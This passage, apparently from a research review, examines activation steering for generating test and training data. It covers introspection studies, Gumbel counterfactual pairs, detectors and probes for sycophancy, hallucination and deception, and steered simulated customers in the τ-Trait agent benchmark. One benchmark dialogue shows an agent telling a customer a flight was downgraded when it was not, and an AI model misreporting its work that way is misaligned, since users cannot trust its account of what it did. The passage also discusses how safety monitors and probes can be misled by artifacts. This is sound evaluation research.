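The rate for sycophancy could be lower. McKenzie and colleagues chose concrete, off-topic features because models have difficulty recognising abstract steering as abnormal, and they did not test safety-related traits. The restart rate also depends on the prompt. Telling Llama 3.3 70B to get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised the rate to 31.7%.

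A model can restart its answer without steering if the off-topic text remains. When the researchers gave an unsteered copy of Llama the beginning of an off-topic steered reply and let it continue, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model on the same questions. About 95% of the unsteered model's restarts improved the answer, compared with about half of the steered model's.

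Odd wording in steered text could distort a test that places a steered reply in the tested system's own conversation history. If the system corrects that reply, it may be reacting to the wording instead of the harmful or dishonest content. A control with equally odd but harmless text would help separate these two reactions.

Searching for correction phrases catches explicit restarts, but gradual recoveries are harder to find. McKenzie and colleagues tried a judge that looked for any return to the topic. Its highest-scoring examples averaged 8.2 out of 10 for recovery, while a human rater gave them 3.3. Some of those replies had never gone off topic.

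### Replies that mention the steering

A generator might also comment on the steering. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) told Claude models that researchers might inject a "thought" into their activations, then added a vector for a word such as "bread" and asked whether they detected anything. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without steering, the production models never reported an injected thought.

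Generators are much less likely to make such comments during ordinary writing. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", only 2 of 50 replies suggested that Opus 4.1 had recognised the injected concept. Even that question prompts the model to comment, unlike a request for advice about a business plan. But Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, were also the best at recognising injected concepts, so the problem might get worse with newer generators.

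Removing a model's refusals can make it much better at detecting steering. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B detected injected concepts in 10.8% of trials at a moderate steering strength. After the researchers removed the direction responsible for refusals, the detection rate rose to 63.8%, and false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%. A team that chooses such a model because it readily writes harmful text should check whether its replies mention anything strange about its own thoughts.

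Searching for the name of the steered concept will miss some of these comments. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, as described in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), argues that models can detect an anomaly without reliably identifying the concept, and that they often guess a common concept. A reply steered towards flattery might therefore mention an intrusive thought about something else.

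*Can LLMs Introspect?* also questions whether these reports show awareness of an internal state or just sensitivity to something irregular. The distinction matters for claims about introspection, but in test data the reports are artifacts either way.

### Pairing steered and unsteered replies

Comparing a steered reply with an unsteered one can be misleading, because models choose tokens partly at random and two replies to the same question will usually differ even without steering. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete et al., 2024) solves this by using the same random draws for both versions.

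A model gives each possible next token w a score ℓ(w). One way to sample a token is to add a random number u(w) to each score and choose the highest total. If the random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, each token has the same chance of being chosen as in ordinary sampling. For the steered version, the researchers keep the random numbers and change only the scores:

unsteered token = the w with the highest ℓ(w) + u(w)

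steered token = the w with the highest ℓ̃(w) + u(w)

Here is an invented example for the word after "Your plan is":

| Token | Unsteered score | Steered score | Random draw | Unsteered total | Steered total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| risky | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.6 | **2.8** | 2.8 |
| good | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| great | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 1.9 | **3.4** |

The unsteered model writes "risky" and the steered one writes "great". Because the draws are the same, steering caused the change. If weaker steering had raised the score for "great" only to 1.5, that word's total would have been 2.4, and both models would have written "risky".

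A team building a sycophancy benchmark could generate each reply with and without steering. If the two versions are identical, steering had no effect on that item and its "sycophantic" label is probably wrong. If they differ, the first changed word shows where steering began to affect the text.

The method also works on existing text. At each position, it samples random draws that would have made the unsteered model choose the observed token. The model chooses the token with the highest total of score plus random draw, so the method first samples a total for the observed token, then samples lower totals for all the others, and subtracts the model's scores to recover the draws. Replaying these draws with steering gives a version of the original text as the steered model might have written it. Many sets of draws fit the same text, so this is only one possible version.

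Ravfogel and colleagues used this to look for side effects in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 8B. They had the original models continue the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences, then generated a counterpart to each continuation from a changed model. The changes included steering for honesty or gender, further training to follow instructions, and edits to a single fact in the model's weights. Few of the sentences were related to these changes, so a precise method should have left most of the text the same. Fact editing was the most precise, with an edit distance of 10% to 15%. Even steering with a single vector changed the text considerably.

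Side effects also appeared in sentences related to the change. One edit was meant to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome. In one pair of sentences, it changed the founder and date as well as the city. Bernard le Gendre established the museum in Paris in 1308 in the original, and Pope Hadrian established it in Rome in 1108 in the counterpart. In 45.4% of the counterparts, the Louvre was still in Paris.

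The number of words that differ between paired texts can exaggerate how much steering directly altered. Once one word changes, the model chooses every later word in a different context, so small differences build up quickly. The random draws are also tied to fixed positions, so one extra word can misalign the draws for the rest of the sentence.

The pairs also depend on the use of Gumbel sampling. Other procedures can give each token the same probability as Gumbel sampling does but produce different pairs. Ravfogel and colleagues defend their choice partly by pointing to its simplicity and its long history in models of decision-making, but no one can confirm from the model's output that it is the right one.

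*Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses recovered draws to control how closely a new text follows a reference, which in that paper is a piece of student writing. A team could try the same approach with a natural honest reply as the reference, to keep the steered version from changing more than necessary.

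## Steered examples for safety detectors

A safety detector trained on steered text can learn the artifacts of steering instead of the property it should detect. Deshpande and colleagues trained detectors on steered examples and tested them on unsteered ones. For some properties, steering gave better training data than prompting, but only at some settings. The study used steered text only for training, so it doesn't show whether such text makes a good test set.

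### How the study worked

The researchers wanted detectors for unfaithful answers (those that a supplied document does not support), toxic sentence completions, hallucinated facts and sycophancy. The unfaithful examples came from RAGTruth and the toxic ones from RealToxicityPrompts, both public datasets. The hallucination and sycophancy examples came from contrastive pairs that Panickssery and colleagues built for steering research, so they are not replies from deployed assistants. An example counted as toxic if its toxicity score was at or above the dataset's 60th percentile, so some examples labeled toxic might not be very toxic.

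For each property, the researchers used 128 contrastive pairs to compute steering vectors for OLMo 2, an open model, in its 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions. They compared four methods:

- Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) takes the mean difference in activations, as in the standard recipe.
- Normalised CAA rescales that vector to length 1, so that α alone sets the strength.
- Logistic regression trains a linear classifier to separate good from bad examples and uses its weights as the direction.
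- Recursive Feature Machines (RFM) repeatedly fit a more flexible classifier and find the direction its predictions depend on most.

The researchers prompted the model for a normal reply and added the vector at every layer, so any bad behaviour had to come from the vector. They generated 100 replies at each of ten strengths from 0.1 to 1.0, for a total of 320 small datasets.

They measured success, coherence and diversity. A judge model rated success from 1 to 5, based on how strongly each reply showed the property. They measured coherence with the coherence score of a reward model, which is trained to predict human ratings of text. A general quality score would have marked down fluent replies for being harmful.

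The study measured diversity at two levels. Sample-level diversity is how varied the vocabulary is within one reply. Set-level diversity is how much the replies differ from each other. The study measured set-level diversity by the share of four-word sequences that are unique and by how far a compression program can shrink the whole set, since repetitive text compresses well. If five hundred replies each used a rich vocabulary but all opened with the same compliment, only set-level diversity would be low.

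The detector was Mistral-7B, which the researchers fine-tuned to answer questions such as "Is the assistant response sycophantic?". In each training set, they replaced every real bad example with a steered one and kept the real good examples. They then tested the detector on the dataset's original good and bad examples.

### What stronger steering did to the text

As steering strength rose, success mostly increased and coherence fell. Set-level diversity fell sharply in seven of the eight combinations of model and property, with correlations as strong as −0.93. It rose only for sycophancy in the 7-billion-parameter model, but that rise may reflect garbled text, which compresses poorly, as diverse text does. Vocabulary diversity within single replies declined less, so a team that reads replies one at a time could easily miss the loss of variety across the set.

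As described earlier, steering mostly shortened replies in the smaller model and lengthened them in the larger one. This matters because length can be a strong cue for a detector. In ordinary question answering, wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that length alone detected Mistral's wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.693, almost the same as the 0.694 of EigenScore, a method that analyses the model's internal states. Steering the smaller OLMo model towards hallucination with plain CAA made replies shorter, with a correlation of −0.79 between steering strength and length. A detector trained on those replies could learn to associate hallucination with short replies, the opposite of the usual pattern.

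### Which settings gave useful training data

The smaller model had the better balance of success, coherence and diversity, so the researchers used only that model to train detectors. They tested every combination of four properties, four methods and seven strengths from 0.4 to 1.0, for a total of 112 runs. The table shows each detector's AUROC on the original test examples.

| Property | Trained on original data | Trained on prompted data | Best steered run | Steered runs that beat prompting |
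|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithfulness | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 | 19 of 28 |
| Sycophancy | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 | 8 of 28 |
| Hallucination | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 2 of 28 |
| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 | 0 of 28 |

The best steered run beat prompting on three of the four properties, but only 29 of the 112 steered runs beat prompting. The best run for hallucination came close to the original data, but the best runs for the other three properties fell well short. Steering closed about a fifth of the gap between prompted and original data for sycophancy, and about half for unfaithfulness.

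The "best" column overstates steering's advantage because it compares the highest test score from 28 steered runs with the score from a single prompted run. A fairer comparison uses the steered run that scores highest on separate validation data. Steering then no longer beats prompting on hallucination (0.988 against 0.989), but it still clearly wins on sycophancy, with a score of 0.771, and on unfaithfulness, with about 0.69.

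The prompted data was also at a disadvantage because the prompt for sycophantic replies asked for two sentences at most and told the model to be as brief as possible, whereas steered replies could run to 256 tokens. A detector trained on the prompted set might have learned to treat short replies as sycophantic. Deshpande and colleagues refined their prompts over four to six rounds, but a prompt without the length limit might have done better.

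The study also did not train a detector on only the 228 real bad examples used to compute and tune each vector, so we can't tell whether steering adds anything to them. Adding steered examples to the full original data made little difference because the detector already did well with the real examples alone.

Small changes in steering strength could ruin the data. With plain CAA, the hallucination detector scored 0.988 at a strength of 0.4, 0.941 at 0.6 and 0.653 at 0.7. The steered replies had probably become so damaged that the detector learned to recognise damaged text. Normalised CAA and logistic regression were safer, and accounted for 22 of the 29 runs that beat prompting.

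The researchers also tried steering one layer at a time, using normalised CAA on unfaithfulness. They report that 12 of the 24 runs beat prompting, which brings the total to 41 of 136, but their results table shows only 11 that did. The best run scored 0.692, about the same as steering at every layer. All seven all-layer runs with the same method beat prompting, so steering at every layer needed less searching.

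### Why toxic text is difficult

Steering barely made the OLMo models more toxic, which may be enough to explain the failure on toxicity. But a model that readily writes toxic text can still produce poor training data. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, used models with altered activations to rewrite neutral sentences as toxic ones. They prompted for toxicity instead of adding a toxicity vector, so their study is related evidence but doesn't test steering.

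The pairs were used to train models that remove toxicity from text. Models trained on human-written toxic sentences scored 0.481 overall. Training on generated versions of the same dataset gave 0.428 to 0.459, and starting from negative film reviews gave 0.322 to 0.362.

Pletenev and colleagues attribute the poor results to a narrow vocabulary. One Qwen model used its most common swear word 15,413 times, while the most common one in the human data appeared 6,080 times. But vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, because the same model's rewrites of film reviews contained 386 different insults, almost as many as the 390 in the human data, and a model trained on them still performed poorly. Those rewrites often changed the meaning of the original sentence.

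Generated toxic text can work better than this. *ToxiGAN* (2026) trains a generator specifically for toxic text, with guidance from a language model. It reports results that match or exceed those from real labelled data in many cases where labelled data are scarce.

### Balancing success, coherence and diversity

To avoid the work of training a detector for every setting, Deshpande and colleagues looked for an easier way to choose one. The table shows how measurements of the steered text correlated with the AUROC of the resulting detector. The last two columns combine measurements using a harmonic mean. In those columns, diversity is the share of four-word sequences that are unique.

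| Property | Success | Coherence | Success and coherence | Success, coherence and diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithfulness | −0.57 | +0.60 | −0.05 | +0.27 |
| Sycophancy | −0.41 | −0.69 | +0.38 | +0.43 |
| Hallucination | −0.77 | +0.81 | +0.29 | +0.31 |
| Toxicity | −0.79 | +0.88 | +0.08 | +0.43 |

The settings with the highest success scores tended to produce worse detectors, so a team that picks the steering strength with the most sycophantic replies is likely to end up with a worse detector.

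To combine the measurements, the researchers rescale each one so that its lowest value among the strengths tried becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. If success ranges from 1.0 to 4.0, a score of 3.7 becomes (3.7 − 1.0) / (4.0 − 1.0) = 0.9. They then take the harmonic mean of the rescaled values, as AxBench does with its three scores.

Suppose a strong setting has rescaled values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, and a moderate one has 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6. Both have an ordinary average of 0.63, but their harmonic means differ:

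strong: 3 / (1/0.9 + 1/0.7 + 1/0.3) ≈ 0.51

moderate: 3 / (1/0.6 + 1/0.7 + 1/0.6) ≈ 0.63

The moderate setting wins because none of its values is very low. If the team left out diversity, the strong setting would win by 0.79 to 0.65.

The combined score is only a rough guide to detector quality, since a correlation of 0.43 accounts for about 18% of the variation. Coherence alone was a much better predictor for three of the properties, but it correlated negatively with detector quality for sycophancy, perhaps because the most coherent replies were barely sycophantic. Unlike coherence, the combined score never had a negative correlation. It predicted quality better with one-layer steering, where the correlations were 0.62 to 0.65, but that test covered only one property and one method.

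The rescaling sets each method's best value to 1 even if that value is poor in absolute terms, so the score can help choose a strength for one method but can't fairly compare two methods. None of the three measurements compares the steered text with natural text, so a set of varied, fluent flattery could score well on all of them even if it is wildly theatrical.

### Why useful training data can make a bad test

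An artifact in the training data can lower a detector's score on natural examples, but the same artifact in a test set can raise it, as in this invented example with two detectors:

| Detector | AUROC on steered test | AUROC on natural test |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to sycophancy | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Responds to short replies | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The steered test ranks the useless detector first. Deshpande and colleagues ran only the natural test, so their results can't show how often this happens.

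Their training sets would make especially poor test sets, because the bad examples come from OLMo and the good ones come from somewhere else. A detector may be able to tell the two apart without recognizing sycophancy. Even unsteered models write differently from people. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found that model replies averaged about three times the length of human ones and used a less varied vocabulary. Using unsteered replies from the same generator as the good examples removes this difference in authorship, but not the artifacts of steering.

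Detectors do exploit such shortcuts, even in unsteered data. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The probes were over 98% accurate on new examples from the same datasets, and a simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well. On two unfamiliar sets of harmful requests, the probes' accuracy fell to between 0% and 43%.

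The researchers then replaced the harmful content but kept the phrasing, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. When the researchers reworded the requests, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless in the models tested. The probes had largely learned how harmful requests in those datasets were phrased.

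*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) trained a classifier on correctly labelled synthetic images and deliberately mislabelled real ones. The classifier performed poorly on real images, which a test on synthetic images alone would have missed. This is an artificial worst case, but it shows that a good score on synthetic data does not guarantee good performance on real data.

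Existing hallucination benchmarks raise the same concern. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) divides them into natural, semi-natural and synthetic. Semi-natural benchmarks use real model errors, produced under conditions arranged to make them likely, for instance by withholding a document the model needs. Synthetic benchmarks create the errors directly. Steered text falls between the two, since the model writes the error itself but only because someone changed its activations. The paper warns that semi-natural data overrepresent the failures that the arranged conditions cause, and that results on synthetic data may not carry over to natural failures.

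Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Steering doesn't obviously solve this. A model steered towards deception may write something false without trying to mislead anyone, and researchers can't tell from the steering setting whether it was trying to.

### Probes and off-policy data

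The Mistral detector takes text as input, but a probe takes the activations of the model it monitors. Most training data for probes are off-policy, meaning that the monitored model did not produce them through its ordinary behaviour. Steered replies are off-policy even when the monitored model generates them, and almost surely no prompt would produce the same activations as steering.

In *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*, Kirch, Dower and colleagues (2026) compared four data sources across eight behaviours and found that the effect of the source varied greatly by behaviour. Checkervarty (2026) reports in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* that the source mattered most for behaviours defined by the intent behind a reply instead of its surface form.

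That pattern makes sense because deception depends on the writer's intent, while a numbered list can be recognised from the text alone. A model that reads someone else's lie may not have the same activations as one that is lying, so off-policy text is riskiest for some of the behaviours that safety teams most want to detect.

Checkervarty tested how much synthetic data a probe needs, using prompted text from four generators. The main probes monitored Gemma 3 27B for high-stakes situations, harmful replies and replies that follow the user's instructions. The high-stakes and harmfulness probes nearly reached their best performance with 80 examples. The instruction-following probes needed several hundred, and cutting their training data from 590 examples to 80 lowered AUROC by up to 0.21.

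The difference came mostly from how well probes generalized from one kind of example to another. A probe trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation scored 0.98 on the other kinds, compared with 0.80 for instruction following. For example, a probe trained on refusals of harmless requests may still miss a reply that contradicts a supplied document.

Checkervarty turns this into a rule of thumb. If a property has K kinds and a probe trained on one kind has an average AUROC of T on the others, the mixed dataset needs about R times as many examples as a dataset of one kind:

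R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

Suppose sycophancy has four kinds and T is 0.8. Then R = 1 + 2 × 3 × 0.2 = 2.2, so if ten examples of one kind give half the possible improvement, a mixed set needs about 22 for the same improvement. The estimate was usually within a factor of two of the measured value. However, a single steering vector may produce only one kind of sycophancy, in which case generating more examples with it won't cover the others.

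Adding more data also did not make up for the data being unrealistic. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 with real examples of the right kind, but levelled off at 0.84 to 0.96 with generated examples of the same kind.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, had more success with prompted data. Their first examples from GPT-4o relied too much on particular words. They fixed this by generating varied situations and then writing messages for each, and by removing examples that a simple word-counting classifier could classify too easily. The best type of probe averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on development data from mostly real conversations and medical records.

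Adding 32 examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved the probe further, and the synthetic data still helped when 256 such examples were available. Combining the two kinds of data is promising for steered examples too, although neither probe study tested it. A detector with a high AUROC can still be weak. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones.

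## Steered simulated users for testing AI agents

Steered models can also play the customer in tests of AI agents. When an agent fails such a test, it may have handled a difficult customer badly, or the customer may have withheld something the agent needed.

τ-Trait is the main benchmark of this kind. Agents solved fewer tasks with its steered customers than with ordinary simulated ones, but the published results don't show how many of the extra failures were the agents' fault.

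### From τ-Bench to τ-Trait

τ-Trait extends τ-Bench, which tests AI agents on customer service. A language model plays the customer and receives private instructions, such as to exchange an item or change a flight. The agent has to find out what the customer wants, follow the company's policy and use tools to read or change a database. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, explain that a task counts as solved only if the database ends in the one correct state and the agent has given the customer all the required information. The original version has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

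The score covers only the agent, but if the simulated customer gives the wrong order number or ends the chat too early, the database will probably be in the wrong state and the agent will fail the test.

*Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (He, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) introduces τ-Trait, in which Llama 3.1 8B plays the customer and is steered towards impatience, confusion, skepticism or incoherence. The prompt contains the task instructions, and a steering vector produces the trait. τ-Trait also adds 35 tasks about telecom and telehealth. The figures below come from the June 2026 version of the paper.

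### How four pairs make a trait vector

The steering method, TraitBasis, uses four contrastive pairs per trait. Both texts in a pair contain the same message from an agent, followed by a customer's reply with or without the trait. TraitBasis computes the vector as the usual mean difference in activations, but averages over all the tokens in each text instead of using a single answer letter. In a preliminary test, one pair was not enough, and using more than four did not improve the results further.

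To choose a layer, the researchers generated ten-turn conversations with steering at each layer and asked five annotators which showed the trait most clearly. This method favours a layer where the trait is obvious, but the customer may remember its task better at a different layer.

To mix traits, they add the vectors, each multiplied by its own intensity:

mixed vector = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂

The replies in the published pairs for skepticism and confusion differ in more than those two traits. In one skepticism pair, an agent tells the customer to deactivate an old device. The ordinary customer agrees, while the skeptical one doubts that it will help. The customer says they don't understand in only one of the four "confused" replies. In the others, the customer complains about a slow refund, calls a link a scam and leaves, or asks whether the agent is serious. The ordinary replies are all friendly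 and mostly cooperative.

The confusion vector therefore probably contains hostility and refusal too. A simulated customer steered with it might refuse to cooperate even though a confused person would try to help.

### Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

He et al. compared steering with three other ways to simulate a customer: prompting GPT-4.1, fully fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on about 13,000 examples, and training a separate LoRA add-on for each trait on about 3,000 examples. Each method produced 240 ten-turn conversations from 20 scenarios.

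At least three annotators judged each item. For realism, they chose the better of two conversations, and the researchers converted the choices into Elo ratings. For fidelity, the annotators picked which of two conversations had the trait set higher. For stability, they compared the first four customer turns with the last four. For mixing, they named the two traits in a new set of five-turn conversations.

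| Method | Realism (Elo) | Higher setting identified | Trait fades / grows / stays the same | Both mixed traits identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1530 | 75.0% | 94.3% / 4.4% / 1.3% | 37.9% |
| Full fine-tuning | 1561 | 95.0% | 65.7% / 29.4% / 5.0% | 51.9% |
| LoRA | 1285 | 68.8% | 86.0% / 9.6% / 4.5% | not tested |
| Steering | 1624 | 97.5% | 22.9% / 52.4% / 24.8% | 62.5% |

Steering came first on every measure, but its lead over full fine-tuning is small on two of them. The Elo gap means people would prefer the steered conversation about 59% of the time, and the error ranges overlap. The fidelity test had 80 pairs per method, so the difference between 97.5% and 95% is two pairs.

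The biggest advantage is that the trait rarely fades. It usually grows, which He and colleagues describe as realistic escalation. But the annotators judged only whether the trait grew, not whether a real customer would react that way. The growth could be a by-product of steering, since each new turn builds on earlier steered turns. A simulated customer set to medium impatience might therefore be extremely impatient by the time the agent needs a final confirmation.

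This stability also depends on the model. When the researchers steered Qwen3-8B instead, the trait faded in 62.6% of conversations, compared with 72.6% after fine-tuning.

The prompts may explain some of the differences between methods. The steered customer's prompt, included in the published version by He and colleagues, encourages the customer to express emotions and concerns and limits it to two sentences per turn. The fine-tuned models' prompt for high impatience specified "mild frustration without rudeness". A fairer comparison would use the same model and base prompt for every method.

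### Why people and the judge model disagreed

The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the conversations. On mixed traits, its ranking was the reverse of the human one:

| Method | Both traits identified by people | Both traits identified by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 37.9% | 70.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | 51.9% | 54.4% |
| Steering | 62.5% | 21.7% |

Choosing one of the six possible pairs of traits at random would be right about 17% of the time. Claude did only slightly better on the steered conversations.

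He and colleagues think Claude relied on explicit phrases such as "I'm confused", which the prompted customers used often. The human results suggest that prompted customers often showed only one of the two traits. When GPT-4.1 had to be both impatient and incoherent, people detected impatience in every conversation but incoherence in only 2.5%. The steered customers were more balanced, with impatience detected in 95% of conversations and incoherence in 42.5%.

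Claude also rated the fine-tuned customers as more realistic than the steered ones. He and colleagues suggest that Claude prefers predictable text, but their evidence is weak. The fine-tuned text was more predictable in about 80% of the cases where Claude preferred it, but it was also more predictable in 72% to 84% of all comparisons, depending on the model used to measure predictability. The figure could therefore be about 80% even if Claude's preferences were unrelated to predictability.

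The human judgments are better evidence that people recognise the traits. But the annotators did not check whether the simulated customers followed their instructions, which matters more when the conversation is used to score an agent.

### How much agent success fell

The table shows the average relative change in each agent's success rate across the four traits, with three runs per task. For example, a fall from 60% to 30% would be a change of −50%.

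| Agent | Airline | Retail | Telecom and telehealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | −13.2% | −2.1% | −5.5% |
| GPT-4o | −5.7% | −28.1% | −12.8% |
| Kimi K2 | −8.7% | −30.0% | −12.2% |
| GPT-5 | −20.4% | −39.6% | −19.9% |

The largest drop was 62.6%, for GPT-5 with impatient retail customers. No single trait was hardest for every agent. All four agents date from 2024 or 2025, so current agents might do better.

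The paper summarises these results inconsistently. The abstract gives an average fall of 4% to 20%, but averaging each agent's three figures in the table gives about 7% for GLM-4.5 and 27% for GPT-5. The introduction and conclusion give a maximum of 46%, which matches Kimi K2's result with confused retail customers but not GPT-5's. The results section names three agents, while the table has four. That section also reports falls in every domain, although GLM-4.5 did slightly better with skeptical customers in retail and in the combined telecom and telehealth results.

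Some of the smaller drops could be due to chance. GPT-4o solved about 45% of the telecom and telehealth tasks when an unsteered Llama model played the customer, so its 11.5% relative drop with skeptical customers is about 5 percentage points. With 35 tasks and three runs each, the standard error of such a difference is about 7 points if the runs are independent. The 28% to 40% drops in retail are much harder to explain by chance.

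He and colleagues also modified 200 multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests whether a model calls the right software functions with the right inputs. A steered model rewrote the requests to show a trait while keeping their intent. Average success fell by 56% for GPT-4o and 66% for Kimi K2. With skeptical requests, Kimi K2's success fell by 80%.

These drops are even larger than those in τ-Trait, but the researchers report no check that the rewritten requests kept every necessary detail. If a rewrite leaves out a file name, even a perfect agent may be unable to make the right call. Comparing each rewritten request with the original would be a fairly easy way to check.

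### Whether the customer or the agent failed

A published airline dialogue shows how hard it can be to assign blame. The customer's instructions are to downgrade all business-class flights to economy, and they describe the customer as a bit angry but "willing to cooperate with the agent". Kimi K2 passed with an unsteered customer.

The customer steered towards skepticism behaved in a way that conflicted with the instructions. It first asked why it should provide any details. It eventually gave its user ID but called that "the only thing I'm cooperating with right now" and complained about having to give the reservation numbers.

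But the agent also made a serious mistake. The user ID was enough for the agent to look up the reservations, as it had done in the successful run. Instead of downgrading one flight, the agent submitted an update that kept it in business class, then told the customer that the flight was now in economy. The customer accepted this and ended the chat. The benchmark counts the conversation as one failure, although the customer and the agent both contributed to it.

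In a telehealth example, the patient seems more clearly at fault. The agent offered several appointment times and asked the patient to choose one. The patient asked for a date that had already passed, then asked for more explanation, and then ended the chat without choosing. The company's policy forbids booking without explicit confirmation, so the agent could not have completed the task. The agent did make one mistake, which was to accept the past date at first.

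Neither the paper nor its appendices report a test of whether steered customers still follow their instructions. The only check on the simulator compares unsteered Llama with GPT-4o as the customer. A GPT-4o agent solved 40% of airline tasks with the Llama customer and 35% with the GPT-4o customer. In retail, it solved 55% and 60%, respectively. The two simulators could still make different mistakes despite these similar success rates.

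Some of the retail tasks that GPT-5 failed with the steered customer were probably still solvable. If steering had made 30% of retail tasks impossible for any agent, GLM-4.5 should have lost about 30% of its successes, but it lost only 2.1%. This evidence isn't conclusive, because GLM-4.5 may have solved a different set of tasks before steering, and a steered customer can react differently to each agent.

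### How often simulated customers make mistakes

Llama 3.1 8B is a risky choice for simulating customers even without steering. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) compared simulated customers with people on τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-Bench. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 61% of conversations with people but only 40% with unsteered Llama. A language model classified the failures using categories that a researcher had reviewed. It attributed 35% of the failures with Llama to the user, compared with 21% of those with people.

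Removing the failures blamed on the user or the test environment does not close the gap. Kantharuban and Mueller calculate

adjusted success = successes / (successes + failures blamed on the agent)

which gives 53% with Llama and 75% with people. A poor simulator may therefore also cause mistakes that look like the agent's. The two figures do not compare the same conversations, though, because each group excludes different failures.

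Adding a persona can make the problem worse. When the researchers gave Llama prompted personas taken from real conversations, the user's share of the blame rose to about half and the agent's success rate fell to between 18% and 26%. Steering might behave differently from prompting, but a small model may struggle to maintain a personality and follow complicated instructions at the same time.

The type of mistake a simulated user makes also affects the agent's success rate. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and changed only the simulated user. Across seven simulated users and 375 tasks, the agent's average success rate ranged from 64% to 80%. When users deviated from their goal, for example by stopping early or accepting the wrong outcome, the agent's pass rate was about 52 percentage points lower. The most common mistake, giving information before the agent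 asked for it, lowered the pass rate by only about 4 points. In both published τ-Trait dialogues, the customer makes the more damaging kind of mistake by leaving before the agent has finished the task.

Simulated users can be unreliable even when they run on a large model. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026), simulated users based on Qwen3 235B failed 137 of 500 workflows with an ordinary simulation method. The assistant chose the right tool more than 99.9% of the time, so it caused almost none of these failures. About half of the users' errors were goal drift, such as skipping a step or doing tasks out of order. A method designed to keep users on track reduced failed workflows to 34.

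Simulated users in some benchmarks have much lower error rates. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) found 4 incorrect replies among 312 from its simulated user. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) separated harmless user errors from those that could stop even a correct agent from succeeding, and found the serious kind in only 4 of 194 conversations. τ-Trait could use the same categories, but annotators would need to distinguish impatience from a refusal that makes the task impossible.

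### How simulated customers differ from real ones

τ-Trait does address a real weakness in ordinary simulations. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-Bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulated customers were too cooperative. About 49% of GPT-4o's turns were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and only 1% were short, compared with 29%. Most general-purpose simulators led to higher agent success than the 64% measured with people, with some reaching 78%.

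An agent that does well with these customers may therefore struggle with impatient or uncooperative people. But a simulator that lowers an agent's success rate is not necessarily more realistic. Success rates were lower with each of four models trained to imitate users or other people than with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complex instructions.

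Making a simulator more human in some ways can make it less accurate overall. Zhou and colleagues wrote a new persona prompt for GPT-5-mini based on their findings. The prompt made some of the model's behaviour more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and its effect on agent success became less like that of people.

Real customers also differ in dialect. Seshadri and colleagues found that a GPT-4o agent succeeded in 51% of conversations with American participants who spoke Standard American English and 39% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Tests with simulated users predicted the agent's success less accurately for the second group. Steering towards "incoherence" would not reproduce this difference, because a dialect is not disorganised speech.

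The benchmark's score can also differ from a customer's view. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, τ-Bench scored some conversations as failures, but people considered 71% of these successful. A lower τ-Trait score therefore does not measure how many customers would leave dissatisfied.

### A control that would separate the causes

The missing experiment would keep the customer's trait but prevent the customer from breaking its instructions. A second, unsteered model would check each customer turn before the agent sees it, and reject any turn that changes the goal, invents a fact, refuses for a second time to give a necessary detail, or ends the chat too early. The steered model would then try again. The customer could still be rude, slow to answer or reluctant at first. This would also test He and colleagues' claim that the skeptical customer provides information if the agent persists.

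The unsteered customer needs the same check because it makes mistakes too. Here are some invented results:

| Customer | Agent success without the check | Agent success with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 60% | 66% |
| Steered | 36% | 57% |
| Fall | 24 points | 9 points |

In this example, the fall shrinks from 24 points to 9 when both customers follow their instructions. The remaining 9 points are better evidence that the agent struggles with the trait itself. If the fall had stayed near 24 points, the evidence that agents are fragile would be much stronger.

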